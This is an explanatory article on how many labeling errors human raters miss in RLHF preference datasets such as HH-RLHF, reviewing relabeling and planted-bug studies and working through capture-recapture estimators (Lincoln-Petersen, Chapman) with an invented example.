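# Estimating how many errors human raters miss in preference training data

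## What is an error in preference data, and why can the missed ones not simply be counted?

Preference data are records of people comparing answers written by an AI system. Each record, called a preference pair, contains one prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the response a human rater judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these pairs to teach a model which answers people want. Raters make mistakes, and some stay in the finished dataset because nobody notices them. Capture-recapture, a family of methods known from wildlife counts, can be used to estimate how many mistakes were missed. These methods estimate the size of a partly unseen population from the overlap between incomplete lists of its members. Here the population is the wrong labels, and the lists come from separate reviews of the same data.

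*Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) reprints a short pair from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. The prompt asks what year Nebraska joined the union, and the two responses are "1867" and "What year?". The rater preferred "1867". To collect such a label, a developer shows a rater both responses and asks for a choice, usually on a scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Some projects ask several people about each pair. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, three to five raters judged each pair independently and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The stored label is the average of the three scores that agree most, rounded to a whole number.

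A reward model learns from the pairs to score any response. During training, it scores both responses in a pair, and the training procedure adjusts it until the preferred response tends to score higher. After many thousands of pairs, it can score responses that no rater saw. Developers then train another model, the one users interact with, to produce responses with high scores. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A wrong label pushes the reward model to score the worse response higher, though how much damage a given share of wrong labels does is a separate question.

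### Four things that go by the name of noise

Engineers often call any unreliable label "noise", whether it comes from a slip by the rater, a flaw the rater did not see, a difference of taste, or a pair with no right answer. Only slips and unseen flaws can result in missed errors.

The simplest errors are slips, in which a rater clicks the wrong button or misunderstands the instructions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) also includes sloppiness and faults in the labeling interface. If the rater of the Nebraska pair had clicked "What year?" by accident, the stored label would contradict that rater's own judgment.

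A careful rater can also miss something in the text. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found an example among the items that researchers use to test reward models. The prompt asks about business etiquette in Japan. The response marked as better contains the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the other response covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality. Land and Bikel attribute this label to a judge that favored length, but a human rater who knew little about Japan could easily have made the same choice. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons raters misjudge what they read.

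Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, without either side making a mistake. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Some people prefer the long answer and others the short one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes this example in its study of two datasets with several raters per pair. Raters chose opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly. In samples of the disputed pairs, length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disputes, while mistakes and other breakdowns in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. Many disputes had more than one cause. Counting every dispute as a labeling error would therefore greatly inflate the count, although some disputes do point to a real mistake.

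Some pairs have no right answer. In another HH-RLHF example, the prompt asks for the best book series of all time, and both responses ask the user a question instead of answering. The rater picked one, and it is hard to see what could prove that choice wrong. Some labeling schemes let raters indicate that a pair has no clear winner. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one with the options "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". When the scale forces a choice, the dataset stores an arbitrary label that looks like any other.

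Such pairs do not form a fixed group that a developer could find once and remove. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate course judge 720 HH-RLHF pairs, with two students on each pair. The students had no clear preference in 20% of the judgments. When the same students scored the responses one at a time, they strongly disagreed about mostly different items. Much of the difficulty came from the format and from who was rating.

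### Do raters have stable preferences at all?

A label can misreport a rater's preference only if the rater had one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often don't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed one on the spot. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. On three occasions, a rater scored the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

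Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person gave to near-identical material, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM and in 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. They then examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the two texts were identical. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to the rater forming an opinion on the spot.

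That sorting rests largely on what the text was about, since nobody can check what the rater was thinking. Ratings on a 100-point scale can also vary far more than a choice between two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear gap in quality do reflect stable preferences. A small test on actual pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is consistent with this. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when the rater had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when the rater had called it "slightly better".

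When counting errors, a reviewer's disagreement with the original label is weak evidence of a mistake. If the original rater might have reversed the label on another day, the reviewer's reversal may also be due to chance. A reversal is stronger evidence when the reviewer can name the fault that decides the comparison.

### Why agreement does not settle it

Collecting several ratings for each pair and trusting the unanimous labels works reasonably well against slips, because two people seldom misclick on the same pair. It works much less well against flaws that raters don't notice, because a false sentence about Japan that sounds right to one rater will probably sound right to the next. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates random from systematic variation between raters, and only the random kind averages out as raters are added.

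*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows that annotators who agree can all miss the same error. The study used single chatbot answers to medical questions rather than preference pairs, but the same problem applies to pairs. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first checked 1,741 sections of text for factual errors. They all agreed on 77% of the sections, but in only six cases did they agree that there was an error. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then searched the same sections. Medical experts made a final check of 834 sections, nearly all of which the annotators had disagreed on or the model had flagged, and found errors in 692. At most 410 of the 834 had been marked as containing an error by any first-pass annotator, so at least 282 of the sections with confirmed errors had been passed as correct by every annotator.

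The experts read the earlier comments, including the AI's, before giving their final verdict, and in 8% of cases the comments led them to change "no error" to "error". In some of those cases, the comments may have persuaded the experts without revealing a real error. Even excluding all of those cases, many errors remain that every annotator had missed.

Consistency within one group of raters can also hide disagreement with another group. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one AI judge with two panels of human raters. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliability scores of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge looked strongly validated when compared with one panel, but its ratings looked uncorrelated with the other's. The reliability scores could not show which panel, if either, was right.

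### An error is relative to an adjudication

If agreement cannot define an error, the workable definition is based on a procedure. A preference pair has a label error if careful adjudication, the final check, would reverse its stored label. The adjudication procedure must state who performs the check, what they may look up and what rule they apply. A verdict of "tie" does not reverse the label, so a pair with no right answer is not a label error under this definition.

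The number of errors found depends considerably on who judges them. When Cecil and Freedman gave the same 834 sections to professional fact-checkers, they found errors in 596, which is 96 fewer than the medical experts found. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) saw a similar shift in *VariErr NLI*, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items and explained every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. The share of items containing an error was 37.6% when annotators judged their own work and 51.6% when their peers judged it.

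The right adjudicator depends on what the raters were there to do. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about facts, in which case an expert or a reference work can show that they are mistaken. Or they may have a kind of authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how a system should behave. In this last role, it is hard to see what would count as a label error other than a slip.

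Every estimate of missed errors depends on this choice, because it estimates how many more labels one particular adjudication would reverse if someone applied it to the whole dataset. If the adjudicator knows no more about Japan than the rater did, the etiquette label passes as correct, and no statistical method will reveal the error.

### Flawed responses are not the same as wrong labels

A response flaw is a fault in one response that the rater did not notice. It becomes a label error only if noticing it would reverse the preference. Suppose the preferred answer in the Nebraska pair had been "1868". The year is wrong, so the response is flawed, but the label is wrong only if the adjudication rule ranks a slightly wrong year below a useless question. If the other response had been "1920" instead of the question, the label would be correct under almost any rule.

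People do confuse the number of flawed responses with the number of wrong labels. *Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) checked 50 examples from HH-RLHF and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were inaccurate. The paper presents this as an error rate in the annotations, but it marked examples as incorrect based on the preferred answer alone, without asking whether the rejected one was any better. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The 40% is the share of flawed responses in a small filtered sample, and the share of wrong labels could be far lower.

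### Detectors and the empty cell

A detector is any person, model or procedure that reviews labeled data and flags suspected errors. Some detectors, such as human reviewers and AI critics, read the text. Others work without it. Land and Bikel's method, for example, compares the answers of 114 models with the stored label and flags an item when the models that reject the label are the stronger ones. Adjudication then decides whether each flagged label is actually wrong.

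A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Its detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of all real errors that it finds. In Cecil and Freedman's study, which used medical experts' verdicts as the standard, a single first-pass annotator had a precision of 87% and a detection rate of 21%, while GPT-5 had 90% and 71%. Precision can be calculated from the flags and the verdicts alone. Calculating the detection rate requires the total number of errors, but Cecil and Freedman could count only the errors that somebody had already found, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

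An invented dataset of 10,000 preference pairs illustrates the difficulty. Working separately, detector A, a human reviewer, finds 120 errors and detector B, an AI critic, finds 200. The same adjudication process has confirmed all of these errors, and 60 of them appear on both lists.

| | B found it | B did not find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **A did not find it** | 140 | ? | ? |
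| **Total** | 200 | ? | ? |

Together the detectors found 60 + 60 + 140 = 260 different errors, so at least 2.6% of the labels are wrong. The question mark in the middle of the table marks the missing cell, which is the number of real errors that neither detector found. If that number were zero, A's detection rate would be 120 out of 260, or 46%, and B's would be 77%. Any larger number would lower both rates.

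A developer has all the other 9,740 pairs on file and lacks only their status, whereas a biologist counting fish has no list of the ones that stayed out of the net. In principle, someone could adjudicate every pair and fill the cell by counting, but careful adjudication is slow and expensive. Cecil and Freedman paid their medical experts $130 an hour. At that rate, and assuming ten minutes a pair, the remaining pairs would take about 1,600 hours and cost about $211,000. A dataset of 10,000 pairs is also small, since Land and Bikel mention a reward model trained on 40 million.

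## What evidence is there that human raters miss errors?

Researchers have looked for missed errors by planting mistakes for reviewers to find, by secretly changing a rater's answer, and by having language models re-check labels that people had already approved. All of these methods turn up errors that people overlooked. But the studies calculate their percentages from different totals (planted bugs, flagged answers, disputed labels), so a percentage from one study is of little use for estimating missed errors in a dataset checked another way.

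### Planted bugs

In 2024 OpenAI tested whether a language model could help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The model, CriticGPT, is from the GPT-4 family. It reads a question and an answer and writes a critique that quotes passages and explains what is wrong with them. The models are long out of date, but the study is still one of the few to examine a company's own rating data.

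To be certain that an answer contained a bug, the researchers paid contractors to add a subtle one to code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without a model's help. They came from the pool of people who produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Contractors who did not know the source of each critique then judged whether it had pointed out the planted bug. Both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT model prompted to write critiques caught substantially more of the bugs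 than the human reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, since people working alone made fewer comments than the models. Some reviewers were also unfamiliar with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The models' longer critiques also contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs than the human ones.

Because the researchers had commissioned the bugs, they knew how many there were and could compare detection rates directly. But those rates apply only to planted bugs like these, which were more severe and harder for people to find than the ones raters had caught in their normal work. Bugs that nobody caught in normal work might resemble the planted bugs, the caught ones, or neither.

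A smaller experiment in the same paper more closely resembles choosing between the two responses in a preference pair. The researchers collected two solutions to each of a set of difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running any code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and showing them critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not help significantly.

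### The "flawless" answers

To check whether raters had missed errors in real data, which planted bugs can't show, McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code, the focus of CriticGPT's training. CriticGPT wrote one critique for each answer in a large subset of this data. Whenever a critique described a problem, a contractor re-examined the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of those cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

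The 24% is a share of the answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% is a share of the "flawless" answers that a second contractor rated, so the two figures do not show that the critic found four times as many errors as a second human. Comparing them requires knowing how many answers the critic flagged, and the paper does not give that number. If the critic flagged half of all the "flawless" answers, its confirmed finds would make up 12% of them. That share would be 6%, the same as the second human's, if the critic flagged a quarter, and 2.4% if it flagged a tenth.

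The reviewing conditions also differed. Contractors who read a critique have a specific complaint to consider, which may reveal a real flaw or lead them to accept a false one. The contractors in the replication had to find any flaws on their own. Some of their low ratings may also reflect stricter standards rather than a missed mistake, since the paper describes no further check on them. All these ratings concern single answers, so the study counted response flaws, not label errors.

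Nor can anyone use the two percentages to estimate how many errors remained. The simplest capture-recapture formula, known as Lincoln-Petersen, needs the number of errors on each of two lists and the number that appear on both. OpenAI did not publish an overlap between the critic's finds and those of an unassisted second human. To make an estimate possible, a laboratory would have to have both detectors review the same items separately and publish these counts (the figures in brackets are those of the invented dataset):

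- the items that both detectors reviewed (10,000 pairs)
- the confirmed errors that the human found (120)
- the confirmed errors that the critic found (200)
- the confirmed errors that both found (60)
- the flags from each detector that adjudication rejected

The laboratory would also have to describe the adjudication and explain how it decided that two flags referred to the same error. Matching flags is easy for preference pairs, because each pair has only one label that can be wrong. But a long "flawless" answer could contain several flaws, so a human and a critic that both flag it may have found different ones.

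### Would raters recognize a wrong label as wrong?

Raters may not be good at catching slips by reviewing their own choices, though this might be cheaper for a developer than other checks. In psychology experiments on "choice blindness", people often fail to notice when someone has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their preference labels are swapped. Fifty people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After ten of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a page that showed the response they had selected, but on four of those ten pages, the response shown was secretly the one they had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people reported none.

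One participant had chosen a response that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second response as "specific and accurate".

Some people who kept quiet had not been fooled in this way. Wu used language models to sort the 200 explanations by the response they described, then checked the results by hand.

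| What the explanation did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

People who described their real choice may have written from memory without reading the page closely. Nine participants noticed the manipulation but reported no swaps during the task, and described it only in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional rating tools often show both, which might make a swap easier to notice.

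For the dataset, the reason for the silence makes no difference. If a rater clicks the wrong button and does not object when shown the result, the wrong label stays. The experiment therefore suggests that a request for a written explanation is a weak safeguard against slips. It can't show how common slips are, because Wu created all 200 of the wrong records. (Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that experiment measured the harm from wrong labels, not their number.)

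### Language models as second readers

Re-checking existing labels comes closer to counting real errors. Usually, language models relabel a dataset, and people then settle the cases where the old and new labels differ.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for label errors in four datasets whose labels record whether a short text is factually consistent with a source. They took 160 examples from each dataset, had four language models judge every example using four differently worded prompts, and averaged the results into a single prediction. The prediction differed from the stored label in between 17.5% and 39.4% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged these examples independently, without seeing the stored label or the models' prediction, and discussed any disagreements.

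Their verdicts overturned about 84 of the 640 sampled labels, or between 6.2% and 21.2% depending on the dataset. Allowing for sample size, Nahum and colleagues estimate that at least 3% of the labels are wrong in the cleanest full dataset and at least 15.8% in the worst. When the models disagreed with the stored label, the experts sided with the label more often than with the models in three of the four datasets. But when the models were over 95% confident, more than two thirds of the labels they disputed were wrong.

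Hiding both labels from the experts was an improvement on the "flawless" experiment, in which contractors read the critique first. But the experts never looked at examples where the models agreed with the stored label, and Nahum and colleagues counted all of those labels as correct. The count of 84 errors is therefore a minimum, because it excludes any mistake that both the original annotator and the models made.

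The study also shows how easily people miss this sort of error. The two experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples they judged before discussing them. Most of the verdicts that changed afterwards went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had noticed something the other had missed. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, did much worse. Three workers labeled each of 400 examples, and 37.9% of the examples that all three called consistent were inconsistent according to both the original and corrected labels. These workers had little screening and agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict, so trained raters would presumably miss fewer errors.

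*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) is a successor that uses newer models but has weaker adjudication. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash re-labeled datasets that test whether a system can spot false or unsupported statements. Two people then reviewed up to 100 of the examples on which the models and the stored label did not all agree. The reviewers saw the stored label and the models' reasons. If they could not reach a consensus, a majority vote decided, with one vote for each reviewer, one for each model and one for the stored label. With a yes-or-no label, if the reviewers disagreed and both models had disputed the stored label, the models' votes would overturn it without a human majority.

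### The same approach on preference pairs

None of those datasets contain preferences, but HH-RLHF does, and Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited it in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*. They gave a language model each pair and measured the probability it assigned to the stored label, then measured it again after showing the model a similar pair with its label. They flagged a pair if the similar pairs changed this probability, in either direction, by an unusually large amount compared with the changes for neighboring pairs. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was wrong.

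Song and colleagues flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test split. The arbitrator confirmed 191 errors among these pairs and their neighbors. The researchers then reversed 142 of these labels and deleted the other 49 pairs as faulty on both sides, so only the 142 clearly count as label errors in the sense used here.

Song and colleagues then gave the same cases to two models from other companies, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three arbitrators confirmed 118 errors, but all three confirmed only 38, four fifths fewer than one arbitrator had found alone. No human checked these verdicts. Other models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the confirmed errors, compared with about 37% of the whole test split. The researchers take this as some support for the arbitrators, but acknowledge that it may partly reflect leanings that language models share.

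Their audit of the much larger training split gives an idea of how many errors a search like this misses. They flagged 8,500 of its 160,800 pairs, and the arbitrator found 3,873 faulty records. They also sent the arbitrator 1,490 randomly chosen pairs, and it found fault with 14.9% of them. At that rate, about 24,000 pairs in the whole training split would be faulty, and the search would have found roughly a sixth of them. This estimate is rough and relies on one AI arbitrator's judgments. The arbitrator also saw every random pair next to its most contradictory neighbor, which may have made it more likely to find fault.

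Land and Bikel's audit of AI benchmarks also suggests that a search can miss many errors even when the error rate among unflagged items is low. Their method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and 81% of these, about 710, had a wrong label or no single right answer. Only 3% of the unflagged items did, but there were more than 18,000 of them, so that adds about 550 faulty items. GPT-5.4 supplied the verdicts based on the judgments of several strong models, so both figures leave out errors that all of those models share.

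The share of errors that AI judges miss also varies between datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compares a pair of AI judges with a human annotator who labeled images without seeing the judges' answers. In one part of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark, the judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels the annotator found. In another image collection, ImageNet-A, they found almost none. A developer therefore can't use the detection rate from one dataset to correct the error count in another.

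### Why published noise rates run from 1% to 48%

Some papers skip the human check and publish a noise rate for a whole dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, list five well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
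| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The figures come from Cleanlab, an open-source program that looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. Pan and colleagues divided the number of flagged samples by the total number of samples and called the result the estimated noise ratio. They don't describe any human check of the flagged samples. The last column therefore shows how often a single detector flagged a sample. False alarms raise that number and missed errors lower it, by amounts that can't be determined from the table.

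The labels also measure different things across the datasets. Pan and colleagues train reward models on scores for single responses, not on pairs, and in their main experiments they split each dataset's scores at the median into high and low groups. The score is a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4 in HelpSteer, an overall grade from 1 to 10 in UltraFeedback, and the severity of harm from 0 to 3 in PKU-SafeRLHF. Severe harm may be easier for a classifier to predict than helpfulness, in which case PKU-SafeRLHF would have fewer labels flagged even if its labels were no better. UltraFeedback's grades come from GPT-4, so its 6.09% is not evidence about human raters.

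The high figure for HH-RLHF, 39%, probably has a different cause. Much of it may come from correct labels that cannot be predicted from one response. The dataset's 321,600 samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the training split, which suggests that the program examined each response separately, labeled as a winner or a loser. But whether a response wins depends on its opponent. "1867" beats "What year?" in the Nebraska pair, and it could easily lose to a response that gave the exact date. Both labels would be correct, but a classifier that sees only "1867" could not predict both.

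Other measurements of HH-RLHF give quite different results. Song and colleagues' arbitrator found fault with 14.9% of random training pairs. Wu's participants, choosing for themselves, disagreed with 44% of the stored labels. In the dataset's original paper, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. The same 63% is consistent with other error rates. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels would be wrong. If researchers and raters erred equally often and independently, each would be wrong about 25% of the time. If most of the disagreements were matters of taste, careful adjudication could reverse well below 10% of the labels.

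## How can two overlapping reviews estimate the total number of errors?

When two detectors review the same dataset separately, a developer can use the errors that one found to test the other. In the invented dataset, detector A found 120 confirmed errors, and detector B found 60 of those, or half. If B also found half of the errors that A missed, its detection rate is 50%. B found 200 errors altogether, so the dataset would contain about 400.

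Starting from B's list gives the same answer. A found 60 of B's 200 errors, or 30%, and A's own total of 120 is 30% of 400. Between them, the detectors found 260 different errors, so they missed about 140.

In symbols, n₁ is the number of errors A found, n₂ is the number B found, m is the number both found, and N is the unknown total. The share of A's errors that B also found, m / n₁, should be roughly the same as the share of all errors that B found, n₂ / N. Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

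N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 120 × 200 / 60 = 400

Two overlapping reviews can be used to estimate the total number of errors without knowing either reviewer's detection rate. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, repeats an argument for this from the mathematician George Pólya. Suppose a text contains e errors, and two proofreaders find shares p and q of them. Their lists will contain about pe and qe errors. If they work independently, about pqe errors will be on both lists. Multiplying the lengths of the two lists and dividing by the number of errors on both gives an estimate of e, because p and q cancel out.

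Klazar also proved that the formula almost always comes close to the true number if the proofreaders are independent and the text has enough errors. But the bound is very loose. With detection rates of 30% and 50%, a text would need about 334,000 errors before the theorem guaranteed an estimate within 10% of the truth 95% of the time. For 400 errors it gives no guarantee, so in practice people use an approximate standard error.

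The same algebra gives a formula for the missing cell:

missed by both = found by A only × found by B only / found by both = 60 × 140 / 60 = 140

Among the errors that B found, A missed 140 and found 60. If A did equally well on the errors that B missed, the same ratio of 140 to 60 applies to them. A found 60 of those errors, so it must have missed about 140. This fills in the rest of the table:

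| | B found it | B did not find it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found it** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **A did not find it** | 140 | 140 (estimated) | 280 (estimated) |
| **Total** | 200 | 200 (estimated) | 400 (estimated) |

### From fish and ducks to software

The estimator is named after two biologists, C. G. Johannes Petersen and Frederick Lincoln, but Laplace used a similar method in 1793 to estimate the population of France from birth registries, according to Schwarz (2025) in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*. Petersen studied fish in enclosed waters in the 1890s but may never have used the formula named after him. Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, examine whether he did and trace the modern method to an earlier measure called the fishing coefficient.

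*Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns* (Lincoln, 1930) estimates the number of wild ducks in North America from ducks that researchers had marked with leg bands. If hunters shot a tenth of the banded ducks in a season, they had presumably shot about a tenth of all ducks. According to a press release from the Bureau of Biological Survey (1930), the US government agency where Lincoln worked, the method also needs a fairly accurate figure for the number of ducks killed that season.

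One of Schwarz's examples has numbers close to those of the invented dataset. Knut Dahl caught 109 trout in a small Norwegian lake, clipped a fin on each and released them around the lake so that they would mix with the others. In a second catch of 177 trout, 57 had a clipped fin. The estimate is 109 × 177 / 57, or about 338 trout in the lake.

Stephen Eick and colleagues brought the method to software in 1992. In a software inspection, several people read the same document and list its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001) compares each inspector to a trap, and counts a defect as recaptured when a second inspector also finds it. The estimate of how many defects remain can help a team decide whether to inspect the document again. Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 review sessions, but could not check their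 estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviews the work that followed.

Reviewing labels works the same way. A's list of errors replaces the clipped fins, so no one has to mark anything. The two detectors can work in either order or at the same time.

### Correcting the estimate and measuring its uncertainty

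The overlap depends partly on luck. If A and B had still found 120 and 200 errors but shared only 55, the estimate would have been 436 instead of 400, an increase of 36. With 65 shared errors, it would have been 369, a decrease of only 31. Because of this asymmetry, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator tends to be slightly too high on average.

In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed a simple correction, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result:

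N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 201 / 61 − 1 ≈ 398

This amounts to pretending that both detectors found the same extra error, then subtracting it from the total. The correction is tiny here, but it matters when the overlap is small.

The statistician G. A. F. Seber gives a formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the reviews could be repeated:

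variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

For the invented dataset, the variance is 121 × 201 × 60 × 140 / (61² × 62), or about 886. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 30. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 339 to 456 errors.

Subtracting the 260 errors already found from the interval for the total leaves between 79 and 196 missed errors. The uncertainty is about 15% of the estimated total in either direction, but about 42% of the estimated number missed, so a developer knows the number of remaining errors much less precisely than the total.

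*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses the same formulas for a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A keyword search flagged 49 markets of the kind the study was looking for, and a search based on meaning flagged 56. The searches had 30 markets in common, so together they flagged 75 different markets. The estimated total is 91, with an interval of 78 to 104.

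Schwarz advises against routinely using the plain interval, although it is easy to calculate. It extends equally far in both directions, whereas chance can push the estimate much further up than down. When the estimate is too low, its standard error also tends to be too small, which makes the interval too narrow. Schwarz's software calculates the interval on a logarithmic scale instead. For Chapman's estimate here, this gives an interval of about 343 to 461, which extends further above the estimate than below it.

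Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the plain 95% interval where the true number was known. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents, shut down parts of the logging system so that some actions went unrecorded, and then estimated the total number of actions from two incomplete records. The plain interval contained the true number in 250 of 277 usable runs (90%). A wider interval, which allowed for records being lost in batches, contained it in 269.

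All of these intervals cover only chance variation, so an estimate can have a very narrow interval and still be wrong. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) give an example in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*. They counted how often files in a huge computer-checked proof used material from other files. For a sample of 1,000 files, a complete index listed 74,660 such uses. When they combined that index with a simple text search, Chapman's formula gave an interval of 90,654 to 91,930. More than 12,000 uses appeared on both lists, so chance variation was small. But 18% of the text search's results were false, which made the estimate about 22% too high.

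### Why a small overlap is a problem

The overlap is the number the formula divides by, so when it is small, a single shared error can change the estimate by hundreds. The table keeps the detectors' totals at 120 and 200 and changes only the overlap:

| Errors found by both | Lincoln-Petersen estimate | Same estimate with one fewer shared error | Chapman estimate | Plain 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
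| 60 | 400 | 407 | 398 | 339 to 456 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,263 | 1,157 | 741 to 1,573 |
| 5 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 4,053 | 1,169 to 6,936 |

With an overlap of 5, between about 12% and 69% of the 10,000 labels could be wrong. The developer can conclude from this range that the detectors probably missed many errors, but it is little help in judging how much a full review would achieve. If the lists shared no errors, the Lincoln-Petersen formula would divide by zero, and Chapman's formula would give 24,320, more than twice the number of labels in the dataset.

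Takamatsu and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the overlap when the lists stay the same length. Halving the overlap therefore makes the variance about eight times as large and the standard error nearly three times as large.

A small overlap can also result from reviewing too few pairs. Suppose A and B test the method on 850 pairs with the same error rate as the full dataset. Those pairs would contain about 34 errors. A might find 10 of them and B 17, with 5 found by both. Chapman's estimate would be 32, with a plain interval of about 19 to 45. But A and B would already have found 22 different errors between them, so the total could not be as low as 19.

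Schwarz gives a rule of thumb for planning, based on the expected number of shared finds. About 16 should give a 95% interval of plus or minus 50%, 64 should give 25%, and 400 should give 10%. The rule is too pessimistic for the invented dataset, where 60 shared errors give about 15%. It works best when each sample includes only a small share of the population, as in many wildlife surveys. A and B found 30% and 50% of the estimated total, so chance affects their estimate less.

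A closer approximation to the relative standard error is √[(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.5) / 60], or 7.6%. Better detectors therefore make the estimate more precise in two ways, by increasing the overlap and by reducing the share of errors left to estimate, while reviewing more pairs increases only the overlap.

### What the estimate assumes

Two reviews provide three counts: the errors found only by A, only by B, and by both. The formula uses all three to estimate the total and the two detection rates, which leaves no data to test its assumptions. Theodoro found that estimates could be badly wrong with nothing in the output to show it. A developer therefore has to look for problems in how the reviews were done, and Schwarz warns that almost no real study meets every assumption.

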